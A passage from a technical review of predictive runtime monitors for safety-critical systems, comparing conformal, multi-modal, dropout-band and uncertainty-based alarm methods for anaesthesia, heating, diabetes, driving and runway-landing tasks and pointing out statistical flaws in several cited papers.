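$$E = \max\big(q_{lo}(x) - y,\; y - q_{hi}(x)\big),$$

where $q_{lo}(x)$ and $q_{hi}(x)$ are the predicted quantiles for state $x$. The score is positive if the true margin lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. For an interval from 0.2 to 1.4, a true margin of 0.05 scores 0.15 and a true margin of 1.0 scores −0.4. The correction $\tau$ is the score at the usual conformal rank, for example the 90th smallest of 99. The monitor subtracts $\tau$ from the lower quantile and adds it to the upper one.

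If the predicted quantiles are 0.2 and 1.4 and the correction $\tau$ is 0.3, the calibrated interval runs from −0.1 to 1.7. The predicted quantiles alone suggest that the state is safe, but the calibrated interval includes zero, so the monitor cannot declare it safe. The correction can also be negative if the network's intervals are too wide on the calibration set. With a $\tau$ of −0.1, the interval shrinks to between 0.3 and 1.3.

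The interval's width depends on the predicted quantiles, so a state with more varied futures gets a wider interval. The correction, however, is the same for every state, so even a state whose quantiles are exactly right has 0.3 added at each end of its interval if the network does badly on other states.

Cairoli and colleagues aim for the chosen coverage at each state, but the calibration step guarantees it only on average over states. The ranking argument also strictly requires one future per calibration state. The 50 futures from one state share that state's prediction error, so their scores cluster, and coverage can vary more between calibration sets than it would with the same number of independent scores.

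### Coverage and width on four systems

Cairoli and colleagues tested the monitor on four simulated systems:

- automated delivery of an anaesthetic over an hour;
- a heated tank whose pumps and valve can fail at random;
- the heating of a building with two, four or eight rooms;
- a network of two, four or six genes that repress one another.

They used 1,000 training states and 500 calibration states for each dimension of the system, and computed the true distribution of margins for each test state from 500 simulated futures. A state counts as safe if its 5% quantile is above zero, unsafe if its 95% quantile is below zero, and risky otherwise. The table shows some of the results, with data scaled to run from −1 to 1. The "ideal width" is the average width of the range containing the middle 90% of simulated margins. "Uncertain" is the share of test states that are safe or unsafe but have a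 predicted interval that includes zero. "Wrongly safe" is the share that the monitor declares safe although they are risky or unsafe.

| Requirement | Coverage | Width | Ideal width | Uncertain | Wrongly safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia, always in safe range | 88.0% | 0.135 | 0.050 | 14.5% | 2.5% |
| Anaesthesia, eventually in target state | 91.3% | 0.450 | 0.194 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Eight rooms, room 1 | 89.9% | 0.235 | 0.222 | 31.1% | 1.1% |
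| Eight rooms, room 5 | 90.0% | 0.254 | 0.253 | 0% | 0% |
| Two genes, gene 1 | 89.9% | 0.874 | 0.800 | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Cairoli and colleagues write that the intervals always met the guarantee. Of the 28 single requirements for the anaesthesia, heating and gene systems, 13 had coverage below 90%, though only the first in the table fell below 89%. Such small shortfalls don't contradict the guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets and test states. The network's uncorrected intervals were also close to the target, with coverage between 87.9% and 91.2%, and the correction never moved either end of an interval by more than about 0.01. The network had already learned the quantiles well, so calibration changed little in these tests. It would matter more with less training data or a poorer network.

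Average coverage can hide intervals that fit individual states poorly. For the first anaesthesia requirement, the intervals were 2.7 times as wide as the ideal ones, yet they contained fewer than 90% of the margins. Intervals that wide would contain nearly every margin if they were centred correctly, so they must have been much too wide for some states and badly placed for others. Over all the experiments, the calibrated intervals were on average 34% wider than the ideal.

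Room 1 of the eight-room building had nearly ideal intervals, but 31% of its states were uncertain. Cairoli and colleagues explain that in such cases, one end of the true range is very close to zero for many states, so even a tiny error changes the verdict. The margin is more informative than the verdict here, because the operator can see from it that the state is borderline.

At runtime the monitor only evaluates a small network, which takes microseconds on a graphics processor. Training the network beforehand took between 30 minutes and six hours, and simulating the data took about 20 hours for the largest systems.

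### Combining two monitors

Each network is trained for one requirement, so Cairoli and colleagues propose two methods for monitoring "A and B" without training a new one. The simpler method merges the calibrated intervals for A and B. The second takes the lower of the two predicted 5% quantiles and the lower of the two 95% quantiles, then calibrates the resulting interval on margins for the combined requirement.

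They claim that merging two 90% intervals gives 90% coverage for the combined requirement, but their proof has an error. It counts cases where either margin lies in the merged interval, but the combined margin is always the lower of the two. Suppose each margin falls far below both intervals one time in ten, and the two never do so together. The lower margin is then outside the merged interval one time in five, so two 90% intervals guarantee only 80% coverage. In the experiments, merged intervals still covered between 89.9% and 94.3% of margins, but a designer who needs a guarantee should use the recalibrated version. Its intervals were also tighter, averaging 10% wider than the ideal, compared with 19% for merged intervals.

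All these results are for states drawn independently, but successive states of one running system are not exchangeable. Cairoli and colleagues plotted the intervals along trajectories of 20 states and found them slightly too narrow or too wide, but gave no coverage figures. Robust and adaptive conformal methods are designed to restore a guarantee when data are not exchangeable.

### Systems with several distinct futures

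A single interval works poorly when the system can do several different things. Suppose a car at a crossroads is equally likely to turn left or to turn right into a one-way street. Its margin is spread evenly between 4 and 5 metres if it turns left, and between −6 and −5 metres if it turns right. The 5% and 95% quantiles over all futures are −5.9 and 4.9, so the interval is 10.8 metres wide and includes zero, although no future has a margin between −5 and 4. The monitor can therefore only report that the state is uncertain. Better training would not help, because these are the correct quantiles. Separate intervals for the two turns would each be 0.9 metres wide and would show that turning left is safe and turning right is not.

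Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) produce such separate intervals with GenQPM, the method in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*. They call each kind of behaviour a mode.

1. Train a diffusion model on observed trajectories. This is a network that generates new examples by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Here it generates possible futures from a given state.
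2. Generate many futures for each calibration state, and use a classifier to sort them by mode.
3. Compute the margins of the generated futures, and take the 5% and 95% quantiles within each mode.
4. Compare these quantiles with the margins of real trajectories in the same mode, which gives each mode its own correction.
5. At runtime, generate futures from the current state and report one calibrated interval per mode.

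The guarantee now holds within each mode, so accurate predictions for a common manoeuvre can't make up for poor predictions for a rare one. A poor diffusion model widens the intervals but doesn't break the guarantee, because the calibration uses real trajectories. A new requirement needs a new calibration but no retraining, since the generated futures stay the same and only their margins change.

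The tests covered a signal that settles at one of three levels, a car at a crossroads and an agent that moves around a room with obstacles. The baseline in the table is the same method but treats all futures as one mode. The width for GenQPM is the total width of its intervals, with overlaps counted once. The target coverage is 90%.

| Test | Baseline width | Baseline coverage | GenQPM width | GenQPM coverage by mode |
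|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three levels | 23.20 | 93.6% | 10.80 | 90.5%, 90.4%, 89.9% |
| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.37 | 92.6% | 7.42 | 99.7%, 95.3%, 96.0% |
| Crossroads, distance from another car | 10.02 | 90.0% | 11.86 | 93.9%, 86.6%, 89.4% |
| Crossroads with a pedestrian | 15.03 | 91.4% | 8.46 | 97.3%, 92.6%, 95.6% |
| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | 93.5% | infinite | 86.2%, 90.1%, 90.3%, 88.0% |

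Splitting the futures by mode cut the width roughly in half in the three tests where the modes have clearly different margins, but increased it by 18% for the distance from the other car. When the modes have similar margins, there is no gap between them to leave out, and intervals that must each cover 90% of their own mode take up more room together than one interval that covers 90% overall.

The infinite width in the last row comes from two routes that the agent rarely takes. Cairoli and colleagues attribute infinite intervals to a diffusion model that has not learned the rare behaviour, leaving too few examples for calibration. A single infinite interval makes the average infinite, so the table doesn't show how often this happened. An infinite interval is useless for planning, but it shows that the monitor lacks data for that route. The paper states that every mode reached the desired coverage,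 although one mode at the crossroads had 86.6% and one in the room had 86.2%.

How useful separate intervals are depends on who chooses the mode. If the car does, its planner can compare the intervals and choose the safest manoeuvre. If a pedestrian decides whether to cross, the car has to allow for both outcomes. The share of generated futures in each mode roughly estimates that mode's probability, but the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to this estimate.

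### From dropout samples to a band

Ma, Stankovic and colleagues (2020) use a Bayesian approach in *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They train a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to predict the next few hours of air quality or traffic from the last few. They then run it repeatedly on the same history with Monte Carlo dropout, and each run gives one predicted trajectory. At each future time, they fit a normal distribution to the predicted values and take an interval around the mean. Together these intervals form a band that contains infinitely many possible trajectories.

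Their logic, Signal Temporal Logic with Uncertainty (STL-U), checks requirements against the whole band. The band strongly satisfies a requirement if every trajectory in it does. It weakly satisfies a limit at a given time if at least one value in the band at that time meets the limit. Suppose the air quality index has to stay below 50 for three hours, and the band runs from 40 to 46 in the first hour, 42 to 49 in the second and 45 to 53 in the third. The band satisfies the requirement weakly, because it includes values below 50 in every hour, but not strongly, because the third interval extends to 53. If the third interval ran from 51 to 58, the band would not satisfy the requirement even weakly. Ma and colleagues recommend strong satisfaction for safety requirements and weak satisfaction for softer goals such as energy use.

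A higher confidence level widens the band, which makes strong satisfaction harder and weak satisfaction easier. If the user has no level in mind, the monitor can calculate the range of levels at which the requirement holds. In one of the paper's examples, a value has to stay above 8 for three time steps and fall below 10 at some point. The first condition holds strongly at levels up to 20% for the first step, 49% for the second and 68% for the third. It has to hold at all three steps, so it holds strongly only up to 20%. The second condition holds strongly up to 55%. The requirement needs both conditions, so it holds strongly only up to 20%, which is very weak assurance.

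The formal definition of the band has a statistical problem. For $N$ runs with mean $\theta_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at time $t$, the 95% band is

$$\theta_t \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt N$ gives a confidence interval for the mean of the network's predictions, but the monitor needs a prediction interval for the actual value. Suppose 30 runs predict a glucose level with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 6 mg/dL. The formula gives a band from 77.9 to 82.1, which strongly satisfies "above 70". Without the division, the band runs from 68.2 to 91.8 and doesn't strongly satisfy the requirement. Ma and colleagues don't divide by $\sqrt N$ when calculating the range of confidence levels, so the two parts of their method use different widths.

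Even the wider band reflects only model uncertainty, not the data uncertainty from weather, accidents and human behaviour. A suitable dropout rate can still give the band a reasonable width.

### Choosing the dropout rate from the requirement

Choosing a dropout setting is hard because different forms of dropout give different bands for the same trained network. Ma and colleagues consider four forms, which act on either whole units or individual connections and either remove them or multiply them by random numbers. Each form also has a rate, which in their notation is higher when more of the network stays active. They argue that the usual practice of choosing the setting with the best prediction accuracy favours wide bands, because a wide band is more likely to contain the true trajectory.

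Their alternative is a loss that takes the requirement into account. For each held-out trajectory, it checks whether the strong verdict on the band matches the verdict on the true trajectory, whether the weak verdict does, and whether the band contains the true trajectory. Each check counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is 1 minus their weighted sum. The experiments used weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

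Suppose the true index reaches 46 and the limit is 50. A band from 45 to 53 contains the true value and gives the correct weak verdict but the wrong strong one, so the loss is 0.2. A band from 44 to 49 passes all three checks and has no loss. A band from 40 to 42 gives both verdicts correctly but misses the true value, so the loss is 0.6. The loss therefore favours bands that are just narrow enough for a correct verdict. The designer calculates the loss for every form and rate and keeps the setting with the lowest average loss.

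A second loss uses confidence levels instead of the yes-or-no checks, so it doesn't need a level fixed in advance. As written, one of its terms rewards settings where the band contains the true trajectory only at a high confidence level. That favours overconfident predictions, which seems the opposite of what Ma and colleagues intended.

The tests of both losses used 2.9 million air quality records from 437 stations in China and 515,000 traffic counts from 1,490 street segments in New York. An F1 score measured whether the band and the true trajectory agreed on the requirement. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed violations. On air quality, the first loss reached 0.81 and the second 0.76, while the best of the six baselines reached 0.65. On traffic, the two losses reached 0.67 and 0.68, and the best baseline reached 0.51. Some advantage was to be expected because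 the new losses, unlike the baselines, reward nearly the same agreement that the score measures.

Ma and colleagues also used the monitor in a simulation of New York with ten city services and 390 requirements. When a service proposed an action, such as redirecting traffic, the monitor predicted its effects, and the control centre used the prediction to approve or change the action. Over 30 simulated days, emergency vehicles waited an average of 10 seconds, compared with 14 seconds when the monitor used a single predicted trajectory and 20 seconds without a monitor. The average air quality index was 43, compared with 57 and 68 respectively.

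### A margin interval from the band

STL-U originally gave only a verdict or a range of confidence levels. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extended it to output an interval for the margin. At each time, the monitor finds the lowest and highest margins within the band. It then applies the usual STL rules separately to the lower and upper ends. If glucose has to stay above 70 mg/dL and the band runs from 60 to 80 at one time and from 40 to 65 later, the margin intervals are −10 to 10 and −30 to −5. "Always" takes the minimum of the lower ends and the minimum of the upper ends, which gives −30 to −5, so the patient's glucose would fall at least 5 mg/dL below the limit even in the best case. A lower end above zero corresponds to strong satisfaction, and an upper end above zero to weak satisfaction.

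A 95% band doesn't produce a 95% interval for the margin, even if the normal distribution at every time is correct. The true value falls below the band 2.5% of the time at each step. The experiments on diabetes predicted ten steps, so the true value could fall below the band at least once in up to 25% of cases. For an "always" requirement, the lower end of the margin interval, which matters most for safety, could be too optimistic just as often. The actual rate should be lower because successive glucose readings are closely related, but the paper doesn't measure it.

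Dong and colleagues choose the dropout setting with a new loss that uses the margin. The loss rewards a high worst-case margin when the true trajectory meets the requirement, and a low best-case margin when the trajectory violates it. It also penalises how far the true trajectory lies outside the band. This favours narrow bands close to the true trajectory, but the loss has no term that makes the band's actual coverage match its nominal 95%.

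The main test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients, divided equally into adults, adolescents and children. The network predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead. The baseline monitor checked only the mean of the same network's predictions.

| Patients | Warning time, mean only | Warning time, band | F1, mean only | F1, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 min | 23.0 min | 0.54 | 0.93 |
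| Adolescents | 9.2 min | 23.1 min | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Children | 10.6 min | 18.7 min | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The warnings come earlier partly because the bottom of a band crosses a lower limit before its mean does. A monitor that checked the mean against a stricter limit would also warn earlier. For adults, the much higher F1 score shows that the band made the monitor more accurate as well as more cautious. For adolescents, the band gave earlier warnings but a lower score, and Dong and colleagues suggest that these patients' more variable glucose made prediction harder. The paper doesn't report false alarm and miss rates separately, so a designer can't tell how many false alarms come with the extra warning time.

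They then used the margin to adjust the insulin supply. For example, the pump stopped its continuous dose if the worst-case margin for low glucose fell below −20, and cut it to 80% if that margin was between −20 and 0. Over seven simulated days, the time that glucose stayed in range rose from 90.9% to 96.3% for adults, from 80.9% to 85.2% for adolescents and from 63.6% to 74.8% for children. The number of dangerous episodes also fell in all three groups, but the drop was statistically significant only for adults. The new controller could also give the mealtime dose before the meal, which the standard one never did, so the monitor may not account for all of the improvement.

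A test in a driving simulator has a similar weakness. The car had to keep its acceleration between −6 and 6 m/s² while following another car. With a cautious simulated driver, violations fell from 4.88 to 0.51 on average. But the new controller also limited the brake and throttle to 60% when no violation was predicted and the car was above a minimum speed, and this limit alone would prevent some hard braking.

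### Assumptions and guarantees compared

The conformal monitors guarantee average coverage of the margin, either overall or within each mode, if their calibration trajectories are exchangeable with those in use. The STL-U monitors need no such calibration set, but they rely on the assumptions that dropout gives a realistic spread and that the predictions at each time follow a normal distribution. Their proofs establish that the verdict is correct for the trajectories inside the band, but don't address whether the real trajectory lies inside it.

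None of these four papers runs both kinds of monitor on the same task. In the 2022 paper, Cairoli and colleagues argue that Bayesian recurrent networks are inherently poorly calibrated and that Ma and colleagues' guarantees are therefore not valid in theory, but they don't test this. Dong and colleagues mention conformal prediction only as related work. The published results also can't be compared directly, because the conformal papers report coverage and width but don't use the intervals to control anything, while the STL-U papers report better control but not how often the margin interval contains the true margin.

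A designer could also combine the two, because conformalized quantile regression works with any pair of lower and upper predictions, including the ends of the margin interval from a dropout band. This would remove the need to assume normal distributions or a well-chosen dropout rate. Exchangeable data would be hard to find, however, because the diabetes study's samples, about 413,000 for each group, are overlapping windows from only ten patients. To guarantee 90% coverage for a new patient, the calibration set needs one independently chosen window from each of at least nine patients, which would leave only one patient for training the network.

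## Warning of failures in driving and landing systems

The monitors in the previous section predicted margins for requirements written in formal logic. Designers of a car that steers by camera often cannot do as much, because they cannot list everything that might confuse the network. Instead, their monitor can warn when the network's uncertainty score is unusually high. This score does not estimate perturbation robustness or the satisfaction margin.

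### An early driving study

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) tested uncertainty scores on a simulated car travelling at about 15 miles per hour. They ran the steering network 128 times on each image with Monte Carlo dropout. One version of the network returned an angle, and its score was the variance of the 128 angles. The other version gave a probability to each of 200 narrow ranges of angle, which let them compute mutual information, the entropy (a measure of spread) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

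Mutual information is high when the runs are confident but disagree. Suppose half the runs give "left" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the mutual information is 0.37. If every run gives 0.5, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero.

The first test used 200 images that the researchers had labelled by hand as safe or unsafe, according to whether the chosen steering angle would take the car off the road. They evaluated the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The variance reached only 0.64, while mutual information reached 0.77.

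In the simulator, mutual information peaked between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before each of the first five crashes. With a threshold chosen for warnings three seconds ahead, it detected 73% of crashes and had a false alarm rate of 28%. The early peaks are less impressive at that false alarm rate, because if each second of ordinary driving had an independent 28% chance of an alarm, about 80% of five-second stretches would contain at least one.

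### From disagreement to an alarm

Grewal and colleagues also used the variance of the steering angle, but they compared dropout with deep ensembles and set the threshold without data from crashes. Their monitor works as follows.

1. For each camera image, obtain several steering angles, from dropout runs or from the members of an ensemble, and calculate their variance.
2. Divide the drive into short windows and keep the highest variance in each.
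3. Collect these values from drives in sunny weather, the condition the network was trained for, and fit a gamma distribution to them.
4. Choose a false alarm rate and read the corresponding threshold off the fitted curve. The study tried rates from 5% to 1 in 100,000.
5. Warn whenever the highest variance in a window exceeds the threshold.

When the target false alarm rate is low, small errors in the fitted curve can greatly change the actual rate. In an example from Stocco and colleagues, who introduced this kind of threshold, the fitted curve has a mean of 0.038, and the threshold is 0.065 for a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 and 0.076 for 1 in 1,000. If the real scores in the tail were 17% higher than the curve predicts, a monitor set for 1 in 1,000 would raise ten times as many false alarms as intended.

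### Correct, false and missed warnings

Grewal and colleagues looked at windows one, two and three seconds before each failure. They counted a warning in the window as a correct prediction and the absence of one as a miss. They set the limit at three seconds because earlier work in the same simulator found this long enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour, at which the car travels 40 metres in that time.

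The paper gives two accounts of where false alarms were counted. Its description of the method says they were counted in normal sunny drives, but its results section attributes low precision (the share of warnings that are correct) to measuring it in abnormal conditions. If the false alarms came from sunny drives, some monitors had badly wrong thresholds. If they came from abnormal drives, some may be warnings in a snowstorm that the car happened to get through without failing, and many drivers would welcome such warnings. The paper doesn't report false alarm rates, which would have helped to settle the question.

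Its main measure combines precision $P$ with the detection rate $R$, the share of failures that get a warning:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}.$$

The $F_3$ score gives much more weight to detection than to precision, so a monitor with many false alarms can still score high. A monitor that detects every failure has an $F_3$ of 88% even if only 42% of its warnings are correct.

### Detection rates and lead times

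The tests contained 265 failures in three benchmarks: one with extreme weather and day-night changes; one with milder rain, fog and snow; and one with sunny weather but steering networks trained with deliberate faults. Grewal and colleagues compared their monitors with two earlier ones. SelfOracle, by Stocco and colleagues, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. ThirdEye computes attention maps, which show the parts of the image that influenced the steering, and scores how much they change.

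The middle three columns give the detection rate followed by the precision. The last column gives the detection rate one, two and three seconds ahead, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks | Detected at 1 / 2 / 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96%, 22% | 83%, 26% | 95%, 63% | 98 / 95 / 83% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100%, 42% | 89%, 91% | 92%, 100% | 100 / 97 / 84% |
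| Ensemble of 10 | 100%, 42% | 92%, 96% | 95%, 100% | 100 / 98 / 88% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 100% | 90%, 91% | 93%, 98% | 100 / 99 / 84% |
| SelfOracle | 95%, 72% | 84%, 44% | 57%, 65% | 94 / 79 / 64% |
| ThirdEye | 94%, 19% | 75%, 12% | 95%, 43% | 93 / 89 / 82% |

The ensembles did best overall. In extreme weather, however, the ensembles of five and ten raised about 14 false warnings for every ten correct ones, which contradicts the abstract's claim that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms. SelfOracle also had a higher $F_3$ than these two ensembles in extreme weather (92% against 87%), so only the ensemble of 50 beat it under all conditions, although the paper claims this for ensembles in general.

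SelfOracle was weakest on the faulty networks, where it detected 57% of failures. Its autoencoder measures only whether an image resembles the training images, and an image of a sunny road does, even when the steering network is faulty.

Adding members to an ensemble hardly changed its detection rate. The average precision rose from 78% with five members to 96% with 50, but the whole gain came from extreme weather. For dropout, 64 or 128 runs were no better than 32, since more runs only reduce the random error in the estimated variance.

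The ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7. Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 runs and 46.9 with 128, SelfOracle took 12.8, and ThirdEye was about 100 times slower than the ensembles. A single run takes roughly the same time with dropout as in an ensemble (0.35 to 0.5 milliseconds), so the ensemble of five was faster because it needed fewer runs. All these times are for a desktop processor running 16 threads in parallel.

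In extreme weather, the ensembles detected every failure at all three lead times, perhaps because the images were strange throughout the drive. A monitor that warned whenever it snowed would also detect them all, without predicting any particular failure. Stocco and colleagues found that performance hardly fell even six seconds ahead in their own tests, and suggested the same explanation. The moderate benchmark is probably the better guide to lead time. There, the ensemble of 50 detected every failure one or two seconds ahead but only 70% of them three seconds ahead.

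Three features of the study probably make the results look better than they would be in use. First, the table shows each monitor at the false alarm setting that gave it the best $F_3$ on the test failures. A designer wouldn't know that setting in advance. This matters more for dropout, which did worse at strict settings, than for the ensembles, which did well at every setting.

The scores also seem to come from different networks than the ones that were driving. Grewal and colleagues took the recorded drives from earlier studies but had to retrain the steering networks for dropout and ensembles. On the third benchmark, healthy networks would then be processing the view from a car that a faulty network was steering off course. Their outputs may well disagree, but this doesn't establish that a faulty network can be used to detect its own faults.

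The advantage of using the network's internal representation may not extend to other driving systems. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained monitors to predict large errors in a planner's trajectory. A monitor that used the planner's internal representation had an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned trajectory reached 0.924. Unlike the ensembles, these monitors learned from labelled failures, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

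### Ranking and calibration

A warning score only has to rank dangerous cases above harmless ones. Weiss and Tonella, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as any number that rises with the likelihood or severity of an error. The variance of a steering angle fits this definition, although it isn't a probability. Squaring the variance would change its values but not the ranking, so the AUROC would stay the same.

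A score that looks like a probability can rank risks well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose three stretches of road have true failure probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%, and a monitor outputs 10%, 20% and 40%. The ranking is perfect, but each probability is ten times too high. This error matters if the car compares the predicted risk of a crash with the drawbacks of stopping, but it is harmless if an engineer sets the threshold by watching how often alarms occur.

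The threshold can also be miscalibrated, as happened with one of Stocco and colleagues' variants of SelfOracle. This variant used a recurrent network to predict each image from the preceding ones, and its AUROC of 0.915 was close to the best autoencoder's 0.924. Both thresholds were set for a false alarm rate of 5%. In normal driving, the autoencoder's actual rate was 4.6%, but the recurrent network raised practically no alarms. Its threshold was far too high, so it detected only 10% of failures, compared with 77% for the autoencoder. Its low false alarm rate is evidence that the gamma distribution doesn't fit for this variant, since a well-fitted curve would have given a rate of about 5%. Stocco and colleagues, however, regard the low false alarm rates as confirmation that the distribution fits.

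### When failures are rare

A monitor can have good detection and false alarm rates and still be wrong in most of its warnings. If a share $\pi$ of windows precede a failure, and the monitor has detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, the share of its warnings that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If 1% of 10,000 windows precede a failure, a monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate warns before 95 of the 100 failures, but also in 495 of the 9,900 harmless windows. Only 95 of its 590 warnings, or 16%, are correct. Perfect detection would raise this to just 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 49%.

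Precision measured on a benchmark doesn't carry over to the road, because it depends on how often failures occur. In Stocco and colleagues' tests with altered weather and light, about 6% of windows preceded a failure, and 28% of the autoencoder's warnings were correct. If failures followed 1% of windows and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, only 6% of warnings would be correct. Real cars fail far less often than that. If a failure followed one window in 100,000, about 1% of warnings would be correct, even from a monitor that caught every failure and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

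AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. Weiss and Tonella prefer average precision, which is the mean precision across all thresholds, weighted by how many additional failures each one detects. The two measures can differ a lot. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), one baseline monitor had an AUROC of 76% but an average precision of 17%.

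### Acting on a warning

None of the driving studies above let the car act on its warnings, so they don't show how many crashes the monitors would prevent. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested this for a different type of monitor, used on a vehicle that plans its path by optimisation. The study replayed 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the vehicle avoided 82 of them (96%, confidence interval 90% to 99%). The study had not yet tested braking at times without an alarm, which might also have prevented some of the collisions.

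False alarms also do harm, so a monitor that detects more failures can make a car drive worse. *Centaur* (2025) describes a driving planner that switched to a cautious fallback trajectory when its uncertainty was high. The best uncertainty score detected 62.8% of the planner's complete failures. But the fallback lowered the overall driving score with every uncertainty measure, and lowered it more with the measures that detected more failures.

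### A landing system that predicts its own error

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor whose uncertainty has physical units. A network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image. A second step calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from where the corners appear in the image and their known real positions.

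For each coordinate of each corner, the network gives an estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for its own error. Nobody labels the training images with the correct $\sigma$. The network learns it from the loss, which for a normal distribution and a true coordinate $y$ is

$$\ln\sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the estimate is off by 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 for a $\sigma$ of 1 pixel, 1.2 for 2 pixels and 1.5 for 4 pixels, so both overstating and understating the accuracy increase the loss. Over many similar images, the loss is smallest when $\sigma$ matches the typical error. The paper prints the formula with twice the weight on the logarithm, which would put the smallest loss at a $\sigma$ about 30% below the typical error, but this may be a misprint.

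This is ordinary maximum-likelihood training of a single network, without a posterior over weights or a calibration set. The $\sigma$ describes data uncertainty, caused by things like blur or a distant runway, but not model uncertainty. The network can therefore give a small $\sigma$ for an image unlike anything it was trained on. Valentin and colleagues warn that its predictions may then be confident and badly wrong.

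They checked calibration at every probability level. At the 80% level, for example, 80% of the true coordinates should lie below the 80% quantile of the predicted distribution, so a plot of the observed share against the stated one should follow the diagonal. Their network came close to the diagonal but was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing every $\sigma$ by about 20% for safety-critical use. If that correction is right and the errors are normally distributed, the uncorrected 95% intervals contain the true coordinate only about 90% of the time.

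Valentin and colleagues also report sharpness, the size of the stated uncertainty. The typical $\sigma$ was about 1 pixel in an image 224 pixels wide, and the average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. All the networks processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop.

### Catching confident errors

To catch errors that $\sigma$ doesn't reveal, Valentin and colleagues adapted receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a method from satellite navigation. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether their signals all fit one position. If one signal is faulty, no position fits them all. The four runway corners allow a similar check because they give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns.

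The monitor first finds the position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners, giving less weight to corners with a large $\sigma$. It then calculates where the corners should appear from there and measures how far each prediction is from that. It divides each deviation by its $\sigma$, squares the results and adds them up. If the predicted uncertainties are right, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $8 - 6 = 2$ degrees of freedom. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor rejects any image with a sum above 9.2.

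In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. A runway of the known length can't look like that from any position, so the sum was large and the monitor rejected the image. Valentin and colleagues then added the same error to the predictions for all their validation images. The resulting sums were clearly separated from the normal ones, which followed the chi-squared curve closely. They don't report detection or false alarm rates, and they tested only this one large error, so the experiment doesn't establish how small an error the monitor can catch.

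The false alarm rate depends on how well $\sigma$ is calibrated. If every $\sigma$ should be 20% larger, the sums are 44% too high, and a threshold set for 1% false alarms would give about 4%. One set for 0.1% would give about 0.8%. Valentin and colleagues prefer a $\sigma$ that is slightly too large because they say it keeps the monitor sensitive to faults. But a larger $\sigma$ makes the sum smaller, so the monitor would raise fewer false alarms and miss more faults.

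The check misses some errors however well calibrated it is. If all four corners shift to the left together, the picture looks almost the same as if the aircraft had turned slightly to the right, so a wrong orientation fits the wrong corners. For small errors, six of the eight independent ways the corners can move correspond to some movement of the aircraft, so the check can detect only the other two. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the errors of different corners become more correlated, and can't detect a fault at all if they are perfectly correlated. Adding more known points, such as runway markings, would help, provided their errors don't all move together.

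### What a threshold from normal operation guarantees

Weiss and Tonella explain that designers set thresholds from normal data because failures recorded in advance can't represent everything that will go wrong later. Designers can therefore control only the false-alarm rate, and only under conditions similar to those in the data. For example, when the best version of SelfOracle was set for 5% false alarms, its rate was 4.6% in normal driving and 11.9% in altered weather and light, counting only windows that did not precede a failure. When it was set for 1%, the rates were 0.2% and 5.2%.

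Even in normal conditions, a false-alarm rate per window can be misleading. With one-second windows, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 3.6 false alarms per hour of driving, and 1 in 100,000 means one every 28 hours. By the rule of thumb for zero failures, checking the stricter rate would take about 300,000 windows without an alarm, or 83 hours of driving, and more if neighbouring windows resemble each other. Grewal and colleagues had one normal simulation for each benchmark, so their strictest thresholds relied on the shape of the fitted curve far beyond the data. Conformal thresholds would need at least as much data for such low rates.

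Such a threshold doesn't limit the miss rate, which was 23% for SelfOracle at the 5% setting and 44% at the 1% setting. If all members of an ensemble make the same mistake, their variance is as low as in ordinary driving, so any threshold that catches the mistake will also raise alarms during much of ordinary driving. The runway check can catch some such mistakes because it compares the network's output with the known shape of the runway. A steering angle has no equivalent reference to be checked against.

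## Setting alarm thresholds for language model outputs

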